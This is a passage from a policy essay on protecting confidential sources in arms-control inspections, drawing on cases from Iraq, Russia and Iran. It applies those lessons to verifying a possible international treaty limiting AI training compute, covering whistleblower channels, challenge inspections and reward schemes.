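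Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and it now had evidence that some of their equipment had been used to spy. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, but the revelations made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later. The episode contributed to an absence of almost four years, which ended when UN weapons inspectors went back to Iraq in November 2002.

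Blix, who had left the IAEA, ran the new body, UNMOVIC. Its inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan. He wanted governments to be able to give UNMOVIC intelligence about where to look, without getting information in return.

This arrangement also let inspectors test the intelligence they received. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, had described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Germany kept its source confidential and would not let the CIA question him before the war, so the people best placed to challenge his account could not do so. The United States still presented it to the Security Council as fact in February 2003. That month, UNMOVIC visited the place he had named and found nothing to support his story, which he later admitted inventing.

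### Interviews abroad under Resolution 1441

In Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, the Security Council tried to give Iraqi scientists a safe way to talk. Iraq had to supply the names of people who had worked on its weapons programmes. Inspectors could interview anyone in private, choose a place inside or outside Iraq, and help interviewees and their families leave the country.

A scientist who accepted the offer to leave would signal to the security services that he had something to say. His parents, cousins or in-laws would have to stay behind unless the UN moved dozens of people for each interview. Blix doubted that the offer would work. He refused to take anyone out against their will and did not want UNMOVIC to become an agency for defectors. The resolution also did not specify who would give the families a permanent home.

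Private interviews were difficult even in Baghdad. Many scientists wanted an official or a tape recorder in the room. The government may have ordered this, but a scared scientist had his own reason to want a recording, since it could prove that he had revealed nothing. On 7 March 2003 Blix reported that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had agreed to its terms, seven of them in the previous week. He was planning to request interviews abroad, but none had taken place when the inspectors withdrew on 18 March, two days before the invasion.

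The inspectors could have reduced the danger by taking every scientist in a programme out of Iraq, with their families, so that leaving would not single anyone out. OLAF does something similar when it interviews a whole department. But moving hundreds of Iraqis would have required host countries, aircraft and Iraq's cooperation at the border. It would also have meant pressing people to leave when they had good reason to stay.

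### The prosecution of Vil Mirzayanov

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. He had also been responsible for making sure that foreign spies could not detect its work, so he knew what it was hiding. In September 1992, as states were completing a treaty to ban chemical weapons, he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published an article in the newspaper *Moskovskie Novosti*. They revealed that Russia had secretly developed a new, more powerful nerve agent, one of a group later known as Novichok.

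Police arrested Mirzayanov in October, and prosecutors charged him with disclosing state secrets. They did not charge Fyodorov, who had never had access to the institute's secrets. Mirzayanov's closed trial began in January 1994, after more than a year of investigation. He refused to take part and went back to jail for about a month. Scientists and human rights groups abroad campaigned for him, and in March the prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence that he had committed a crime. He later moved to the United States.

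The charge tended to confirm his story, because Russia could hardly accuse him of revealing a secret that didn't exist. But it did not lead to an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect only in 1997, so in 1992 he had no inspectorate to approach in confidence. Even after the inspectorate was set up, Russia never declared the programme. The convention's members added Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals in 2019, after someone used one to poison a former Russian spy in England.

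Mirzayanov probably fared better than he would have a few years earlier or later. Russia in the early 1990s had an outspoken press and wanted Western support, so his release is weak evidence of how a more confident government would treat a whistleblower.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure that would have suited Mirzayanov's information. Any member state can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, whether or not that state has declared the site. The suspected state has no right to refuse.

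The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and 41-member Executive Council, and must name the site and explain its concern. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three-quarters of all its members to consider the request frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. This procedure is much stronger than the IAEA's special inspection, because an OPCW inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, whereas Blix needed the Board's support to press North Korea.

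The inspectors must give the host state at least 12 hours' notice before they land. The state must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. They watch what leaves the site in the meantime. With the minimum notice, the government could have five days between learning of the inspection and letting the inspectors in. It would struggle to remove a production line unseen in that time, but it could shred papers or question employees.

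Inside the site, the host state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through "managed access". It may remove sensitive documents from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking for banned substances. If it does not want inspectors to see every room, they can choose a random sample of rooms. It may take constitutional rules on searches and property into account, but it cannot use them to hide a violation. When it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern about a possible violation another way.

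No member state has publicly requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect, even though the United States has formally accused Russia, Iran, Syria and Myanmar of violating it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections go unused when the suspected state has a great power as its patron. That fits Syria, which Russia protected, but it can't be the whole explanation. States may also hold back because the accused state can retaliate with a challenge of its own, and many governments have military laboratories they would rather not open.

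The accuser also risks an inspection that finds nothing, because the accusation was wrong or came too late. A guilty government can then claim that the inspectors cleared it, and the accuser may have to help pay for the inspection. Naming a site can also expose the person who reported it. Only a government can request the inspection, so an employee with a confidential report has to trust a foreign government with it. That government may prefer to keep the source in place rather than reveal the information in a public accusation.

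Members have usually chosen milder procedures. After the 2018 poisoning in England, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples collected on British soil, which did not require Russia's permission. In Syria, OPCW fact-finding missions investigated attacks, and OPCW teams later named those responsible. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The right to request a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, since any member might use it. This is hard to test, and the deterrent probably weakens each time a member accuses another without requesting an inspection.

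### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Most of the danger described so far comes from the state under investigation. Iran says that the IAEA exposed its scientists to foreign assassins.

Iran has complained about the IAEA's handling of confidential information since at least 2005, according to a later Iranian note that the agency circulated. In November 2011 Iran's envoy wrote that an IAEA report had made Iranian nuclear scientists targets by publishing their names, according to Good Morning America (2011). After a bomb killed the scientist Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan two months later, an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman accused inspectors of passing names to terrorist groups. In June 2025 Iranian media reported that stolen Israeli documents showed the agency had given Israel confidential letters and scientists' names, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*.

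Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites three days after that report, and the United States later joined in. The war killed almost 20 nuclear scientists, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. An Iranian diplomat blamed systematic leaks by IAEA staff for 16 of the deaths (Singh 2025, *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths*).

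Iran has not published evidence that supports this. *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, an article in the Israeli outlet Ynet, reported that the first documents Iran released were mostly personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the agency. Israel also had other ways to find its targets. The Security Council named some scientists in a 2007 sanctions list, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom assassins killed in 2020, and Fereydoon Abbasi, who died in the 2025 attacks. In 2018, Israeli agents stole a large archive of Iran's nuclear files.

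Even so, the accusation isn't absurd after what happened in Iraq. Inspectors collect the names and workplaces of people whom a hostile government may want to kill. An inspectorate therefore has to protect ordinary employees from foreign governments, and its sources from their own governments.

### Iran closes its bombed sites

The day before the first Israeli attack, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. The inspectors could not work during the war, and by the end of June the agency had withdrawn them for their safety (IAEA 2025). The inspectors therefore first lost access because of the war, not because Iran refused it.

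Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA until the country could be sure that its scientists and facilities were safe. Shafaq News' *Iran approves law to halt IAEA cooperation* (2025) reports that all 221 members present voted in favour. The law took effect on 2 July. Iran did not follow North Korea out of the NPT. The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025) reports that the minister said Iran remained committed to the treaty and would route cooperation through its Supreme National Security Council.

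In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a way to resume inspections. When European governments brought back UN sanctions later that month, Iran announced that it would suspend the arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones.

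Another war began on 28 February 2026. In June the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that a new US-Iran agreement required access for inspectors, but Iran said that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). In September Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "materially impracticable" under continuous attack (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026)).

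The Board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the step as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto sanctions. In November, Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran's envoy replied that they were blaming the victim rather than the aggressor.

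The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish how much there is or where it is, though some of it may be under rubble.

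### When a refusal is evidence of a violation

A state's refusal can violate a treaty whatever the reason for it. The refusal is stronger evidence that the state is hiding something worse if innocent states would rarely refuse the same request.

Suppose inspectors ask 1,000 states for access, and 100 of them are hiding a violation. If 80% of the guilty states and 20% of the innocent states refuse, there are 80 refusals from guilty states and 180 from innocent ones. A refusal then raises the chance that a state is hiding a violation from 10% to about 31% (80 of 260). If half the innocent states refuse, the chance rises only to about 15%.

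| Innocent states that refuse | Refusals by guilty states | Refusals by innocent states | Chance that a refusing state is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 50% | 80 | 450 | 15% |
| 80% | 80 | 720 | 10% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has enough real cases to replace them with good estimates. But they show why managed access helps inspectors as well as the host state. A government that can cover its equipment and lock away unrelated files has fewer innocent reasons to refuse an inspection, so a refusal is stronger evidence that it is hiding a violation. Demanding unlimited access gives a government more innocent reasons to refuse, which makes a refusal weaker evidence.

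Evidence from before the request also matters. If North Korea's mismatched samples had already made a violation 50% likely, a refusal in the 20% row would have raised the probability to 80%. If half of innocent states would have refused during a hostile military exercise, a refusal would still have raised it to 62%.

Iran's refusal is harder to interpret, because a government that had just lost scientists and facilities to foreign attacks might keep inspectors away from the ruins even if it had nothing to hide there. The refusal alone is therefore weak evidence of a secret weapons programme. The missing uranium is a separate worry, because Iran is known to have had it. Repeated refusals also add less evidence than they seem to, because they can all have the same cause. If a state refuses five times because it fears being bombed, inspectors shouldn't count those refusals as five independent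 pieces of evidence.

In 2003 Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, but many governments took its long record of obstruction as a sign that it still had such weapons. Saddam had secretly destroyed most of them in 1991 and kept poor records, so his officials couldn't prove it. He also wanted Iran to think that he might still have some.

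## What carries over to an AI treaty

An AI treaty would bind governments but mostly restrict what companies do. Its inspectors would therefore sometimes be in OLAF's position and sometimes in the IAEA's, and they might not know which when a confidential report arrived.

### What a treaty might restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The institute is a Californian group that thinks AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction.

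The draft treaty mainly limits the number of floating-point operations, or individual calculations, used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also restricts research that would make training much cheaper or produce better AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the draft would allow.

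A treaty could also be much milder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that companies must test each new model before wide release to see whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain.

As of December 2026, no international agreement gives anyone the power to inspect AI development. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) described the international proposals as still at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage". Finland and Norway have since led a call, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body would not necessarily have the right to enter a data centre. The EU backs the call, but the US government opposes international regulation (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). By late November, the EU was hoping for a global deal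 after the US midterm elections (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Inspectors would need insiders partly because a violation can be physically small. By a rough calculation, 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would reach the draft's limit in about 29 days and draw around one megawatt. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above ten megawatts but may miss smaller ones. It also describes an attempt by Epoch AI, a research organisation, to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of them to an owner but identified the buildings that housed only 15%. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could find more.

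Forbidden research would be even harder to spot. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide.

### Lab-only and state-backed violations

A violation is lab-only if a company breaks the treaty without its government's knowledge, and state-backed if the government ordered the forbidden work, carried it out or chose to tolerate it.

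A company that cheats without its government's involvement is in much the same position as a contractor that OLAF investigates. The government signed the treaty, will probably be blamed for the violation, and may fear what the company is building. It also has police, courts, tax records and the power to close the site, all of which the inspectors lack. OLAF's experience is a reasonable guide here, and it isn't entirely encouraging, because a willing government may still lack the legal power to search a company's offices, and its prosecutors may take years.

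In a state-backed violation, the government controls almost everything the inspectors need. It decides whether they can enter, its officials or a cooperative company hold the records, and its police can find the source's family. The North Korea and Iraq cases are therefore closer precedents than OLAF's case involving a training company. The inspectors may be worse off than the IAEA was at Yongbyon, because a training run leaves no radioactive waste. Once the logs are deleted and the model is moved elsewhere, inspectors could not tell from the chips alone whether they had been used for a prohibited training run or for permitted work.

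This argument depends on who has a reason to obstruct, not on whether the company is privately owned. A private laboratory working on a secret government contract belongs with the weapons programmes, and a state-owned company whose managers hide a training run from their minister belongs with the contractors.

### When a government protects a valued company

In a third case, between these two, the government did not know about the violation but would rather not see it exposed. Suppose a company exceeds the limit to catch up with a foreign rival, and its government finds out only when the inspectors write to ask for access. The violation is lab-only at that point, but the request gives the government a chance to protect the company. If the government does so because the company matters too much to its economy or its armed forces, the violation becomes state-backed.

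Italy's release of Osama Elmasry Njeem is probably a better precedent for an AI treaty than OLAF or North Korea. Italy had no part in his alleged crimes but had other interests to protect. A government in this position has little need to refuse openly, because it can, like Kenya, supply some of the records and explain why the rest are hard to find.

A treaty can make such protection harder by leaving the government fewer decisions to make. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an unexplained anomaly in a data centre's computing should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state has to accuse another. If electricity and chip records already go to the inspectorate every month, a ministry can't decide to withhold them after it learns what they show.

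Inspectors may not know at first whether a violation involves the government or only a company. The engineer who contacts them may have seen the training run but not know who approved it. A military site or undeclared chips would suggest state involvement, but a company can smuggle chips too. It therefore makes sense to protect the source as if the government were involved until there is good evidence that it isn't. This takes time, during which a company acting alone may delete its logs. But if inspectors wrongly trust the government, the source could be imprisoned or killed, and the inspectors can't undo that.

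### A confidential report about a training run

Suppose an engineer reports that a company trained a model on 3,000 H100s for a month, about three times the draft's limit, in a data centre it had declared for other work. To prove this, the inspectors must enter the data centre and find intact records. The odds below are invented, but they show how much depends on the government.

If the violation is lab-only, the inspectors might have a 0.9 chance of getting in, because the government orders the company to admit them. If so, they might have a 0.8 chance of finding intact records, since the company has had some time to delete them. Multiplying the two gives a 0.72 chance of proof. If the violation is state-backed, the chance of access might be 0.2 and the chance of intact records 0.3, which gives a 0.06 chance of proof.

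| | Lab-only | Equally likely to be either | State-backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of access | 0.9 | – | 0.2 |
| Chance of intact records, given access | 0.8 | – | 0.3 |
| Chance of proof if the report is true | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Chance that the report is true after the inspectors fail to prove it | 22% | 38% | 48% |

In the last row, inspectors initially consider the report as likely to be true as false, and they never confirm a false report. If only the company could be involved, an investigation that finds no proof lowers the chance of a violation from 50% to 22%. If the government would have been behind the violation, the same result lowers the chance only to 48%. Inspectors who announced that they had found nothing would then be clearing the government with almost no evidence that it had complied.

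The middle column is a poor guide to any actual investigation because it averages two very different cases. The inspectors will succeed about three times in four if the company is acting alone, and hardly ever if the government is involved. Their first request helps to show which case they face. With these probabilities, a refusal multiplies the odds that the government is involved, rather than the company acting alone, by eight.

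A treaty's designers could raise the chance of proof by improving either records or access. If monitoring devices kept records that the government could not alter, the chance of intact records in a state-backed case might rise from 0.3 to 0.9, which would triple the chance of proof to 0.18. Raising the chance of access from 0.2 to 0.6 would also triple it, and doing both would raise the chance of proof to 0.54. Better records may be the easier goal, since states can agree on the equipment before anyone has something to hide. But Ansari finds that the hardware best suited to verifying a treaty, such as tamper-proof meters inside the chips, is also the furthest from being ready.

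Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who can't prove a violation first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and then use more intrusive methods than the treaty normally allows. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI chips while they investigate. This would be expensive for an innocent company, but it could stop a dangerous training run without proof. Asking a whole region's data centres to pause would also reveal less about the inspectors' source than asking for a particular log.

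### Which lessons fail

OLAF's methods for protecting sources are relevant to an AI treaty. Its powers are not, because OLAF mostly investigates people whom governments have no reason to protect, while a treaty matters most when governments themselves cheat.

OLAF's leverage over contractors comes from money they have received or want to receive. A treaty inspectorate would not pay AI companies, so it would have no grant to reclaim and no contract to withhold. The nearest substitute is control over the supply of chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a treaty body would track every sale of AI chips, and the council that governs the treaty could require a violator to give up hardware. Losing hardware would hurt a company badly, but the treaty body would need the cooperation of the states where the chips are made or kept.

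Referring a case to national prosecutors does not work when the state backed the violation, because the prosecutors work for the violator. They could punish a company that cheated alone, and the prospect might deter others. But national authorities had yet to decide on half of the judicial recommendations OLAF made from 2021 to 2025, while a training run can finish in a month. A conviction five years later would not remove copies of the model that others had already made.

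The methods for protecting a source carry over because they limit what the suspect can infer about the source's identity. A request for one unusual log narrows the pool of possible sources whether a manager or a security service reads it. Inspectors should therefore word requests broadly, ask several data centres for the same records, and look for evidence that someone other than the source could have supplied.

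Inspectors should also keep the source's identity out of the case file. A small team could deal with the source and pass on only what the other inspectors need, so that nobody on a site visit could reveal the name by accident or under pressure. That team would have to read every request before it went out, because the other inspectors would not know which details could expose the source.

AI could make these methods less effective. OpenAI's 2023 paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on the first Gemini models lists 1,254, according to Baker and colleagues' count. A source is hard to identify in groups that large. But Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. A secret project might then need only a few trusted people, which would make a confidential report less likely and its source easier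 to find. Some people outside the research team would still know something, including electricians, chip suppliers and the officials who approved the budget.

### The EU AI Office's reporting channel

The EU already has a channel for reporting AI companies. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, opened it in November 2025. It is for people who work with those companies, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

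The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that sources can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Investigators can ask them which details would be dangerous to mention. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three designated staff members receive all the reports, and that the EU AI Office needs the source's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give an update on the results within three months, or six at most. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies and advised the Office on the channel, considers the rules promising but says it can't verify how they work in practice.

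At first, the law did not protect these sources from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that employees who broke a non-disclosure agreement would not be protected until 2 August 2026, when the EU's whistleblower directive was due to cover their reports. Someone in California can also use the channel, but would not get the EU's protection.

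The Office gained its powers to fine companies and to demand information and access to models on the same date. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, while the companies whose work it checks have thousands of employees.

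Insiders could be particularly useful to the EU's AI Office because the AI Act relies on companies to report how much computation they used. Companies that train a model with more than 10^25 operations have extra duties, but Ansari points out that the EU has no independent technical way to check the figures, and neither do the United States or Britain. An engineer who knew that a company had underreported its computation might be the only person outside management who could tell the Office.

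The Office is a good model for lab-only violations because it can fine an American company without help from the US government, provided the company wants to keep selling in Europe. It is much less useful as a model for state-backed violations. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a secret government programme could be outside the Office's reach even if someone reported it.

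### Controls on researchers' travel and disclosures

A source who reports a state-backed violation may need to leave the country, and China has recently made this harder for some of the people who would know most. Since early 2026, leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad, according to *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, notes that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether it applies to the families of everyone under restriction.

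China also brought in exit rules on 15 September, which The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes as sweeping. The authorities can stop citizens from leaving who have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. According to 黃, a criminal investigation can also lead to an exit ban.

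China restricts AI specialists' travel to keep technology and expertise from reaching the United States, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. These restrictions and the new exit rules would hinder a treaty inspectorate, though nothing suggests that China designed them with inspectors in mind. A researcher who wanted to report a violation from abroad would need the government's permission to leave, and asking to take the whole family could arouse suspicion. The government could also treat the report as an illegal export of technology, since the evidence might include training code or chip designs.

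US export controls could have a similar effect. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as exporting it, even inside the United States, and may require a licence. An American engineer who showed controlled files to a foreign inspector could break that rule. A treaty would therefore have to state which disclosures to inspectors are legal, as well as ban retaliation. Its members would have to change their secrecy and export laws to match.

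### What the proposals offer sources

Most detailed proposals now include a role for insiders. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include protection for whistleblowers, four include interviews or other human intelligence, and six include challenge inspections. The three proposals below are the most detailed of those discussed here.

| | Scher and colleagues (draft treaty) | Baker and colleagues | Scher |
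|---|---|---|---|
| Protected channel | Confidential, with the option of anonymity | Routine staff visits to a building that the inspectors secure | Secure, with anonymous options |
| Asylum | For sources and their families, with travel documents | A possible incentive | For sources, perhaps with their families |
| Interviews | The researcher's own state may oversee them | Private, with agreed limits on the questions | The researcher's own state may oversee them |
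| Short-notice inspections | Within 24 hours, if the council agrees | A supplement to other methods | Under international search warrants |

The draft treaty offers the broadest legal protection. It covers anyone who reports in good faith, including officials and suppliers, as well as relatives and close associates who may be in danger. It cancels non-disclosure agreements that would prevent a report, and it treats retaliation and unauthorised disclosure of a source's identity as treaty violations.

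But the same article of the draft requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The body might therefore have to pass an American or Chinese source's report to the government the report accuses. The requirement to protect identities might keep the source's name out, but the details could still identify them. Article X does not settle which of the two rules prevails. The simplest solution would be to exempt confidential reports from automatic sharing, though each power might then suspect the technical body of hiding evidence about the other.

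Private interviews are also difficult to arrange. The draft treaty and Scher both allow a researcher's home state to oversee an interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect the researcher from a bullying inspector, but the researcher could not safely report the government with an official in the room. Frightened employees might also ask for a witness themselves, as scientists did in Iraq, so it is not enough to offer privacy and leave each employee to accept it.

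Baker and colleagues propose the best answer to this problem. A company would regularly send all the relevant employees to a nearby office in a building secured by the inspectors. Nobody would stand out, because all of them would go and every visit would last equally long. Employees would not need to trust a phone or computer that the government might have compromised, or get permission to leave the country. The inspectors would have to check that the company was sending the right people, but anyone it sent as a substitute could report the deception.

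During a visit, an employee could also check what the company had told the inspectors. The company would load its declarations onto a computer, and the employee would read the relevant ones while representatives of both sides watched the room but could not see the screen. The employee could then tell the inspectors that a figure was false without handing over any code. This works only if the employee knows enough to recognize a false figure. A government that divided the work into small pieces and chose loyal staff might still avoid detection.

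The building gives some benefits of neutral ground without being in another country. Baker and colleagues also suggest hiring citizens of third countries to conduct interviews, which could be very important. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states in two-party treaties inspect each other 95% of the time. If an AI treaty followed that pattern, a Chinese engineer would have to report to American officials, or an American engineer to Chinese ones, and either government could easily call that spying.

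Asylum raises the same difficulty. The states most eager to take in a source may be rivals of the state the source has accused, and moving to one of them would make the report look like defection. Neutral countries would be better, but none has a strong reason to accept the risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that members might also need to amend refugee law so that people who face persecution for reporting a violation clearly qualify. They cite two American precedents, a 1949 law that let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Neither law could help people whose government wouldn't let them leave.

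### What the proposals offer inspectors

The draft treaty gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. This would make it hard to remove thousands of chips, but it would not stop anyone from deleting a training run's records, which may take only minutes. The short deadline helps mainly if monitoring devices have already saved a copy of those records.

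The council's voting rule is a bigger weakness. An inspection needs the consensus of a council that starts with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. An earlier version of the text, *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, required only a majority, but this would make a difference only if the council grew, since a majority of two is both members. Both versions are weaker on this point than the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council can stop an inspection but does not have to approve it. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors.

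The two powers would have this veto because neither is likely to join a treaty that lets other states send inspectors into its most valuable laboratories whenever they like, and a treaty without them would cover little frontier AI development. Inspections would still be useful against companies acting alone and against smaller states. For state-backed violations by the two powers, the treaty would depend mostly on continuous monitoring and on each side's own intelligence services.

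Scher suggests international search warrants for buildings, files and computers. An international judge, appointed with the host state's consent, would approve each warrant, which could guard against both leniency by national judges and overreach by foreign inspectors. The proposal leaves open who would force entry if inspectors were refused. The ICC has the same problem enforcing its arrest warrants.

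### Spying, false reports and payment

One objection to protecting and rewarding insiders is that it would encourage spying. An employee who gets used to talking to foreign inspectors about computing power could also tell them how the model works, and an intelligence service might recruit inspectors as well as engineers. This worry is reasonable after what happened to the UN's inspectors in Iraq. Baker and colleagues would limit reports to agreed subjects and keep the usual ban on employees handing over models, data or code. The company could ask its staff afterwards whether the inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets. These limits would not stop a determined spy, but foreign agencies already try to recruit AI engineers without a treaty. The limits would also help honest sources show that they had reported only a violation.

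False reports could do much more harm under an AI treaty than they do at OLAF, because the draft treaty lets states respond to credible evidence of forbidden development with sabotage or even military strikes as a last resort. A disgruntled employee might invent a violation, or a rival state might do so to see inside a competitor's data centre. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which would limit the disruption from false reports but would not reduce the harm that a single convincing one could cause.

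Rewards could make this worse. Scher uses the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It pays sources 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. To discourage made-up reports, Baker and colleagues would pay only when inspectors can confirm a report independently. This sensible rule makes the reward worth least to the people taking the greatest risk. With the odds from the worked example, a promised $10 million is worth $7.2 million on average to someone who truthfully reports a lab-only violation, but only $600,000 to someone who truthfully reports a state-backed one. To encourage reports about governments, a treaty would have to rely more on keeping sources safe than on paying them, and protect honest sources who could not prove their claims.

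Scher and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". A government can answer that it agreed to the treaty, so a citizen who reports a violation is upholding the country's own commitment. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders say this publicly and declare secret AI development a serious offence even when a superior has ordered it. Such a declaration would give a source some protection at home and embarrass a government that later put the source on trial.

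That answer is unlikely to persuade a security service that regards the forbidden project as vital to the country's survival, and cash would make it easier to portray the source as a traitor. Rewards are much easier to defend when only a lab is in violation, because the source is reporting a company that has broken the country's own law. A treaty could therefore let each government reward people who report companies, while the international body offers only protection and a new home to people who report governments. Sources might not know which kind of violation they are reporting, so protection would have to be available from first contact.
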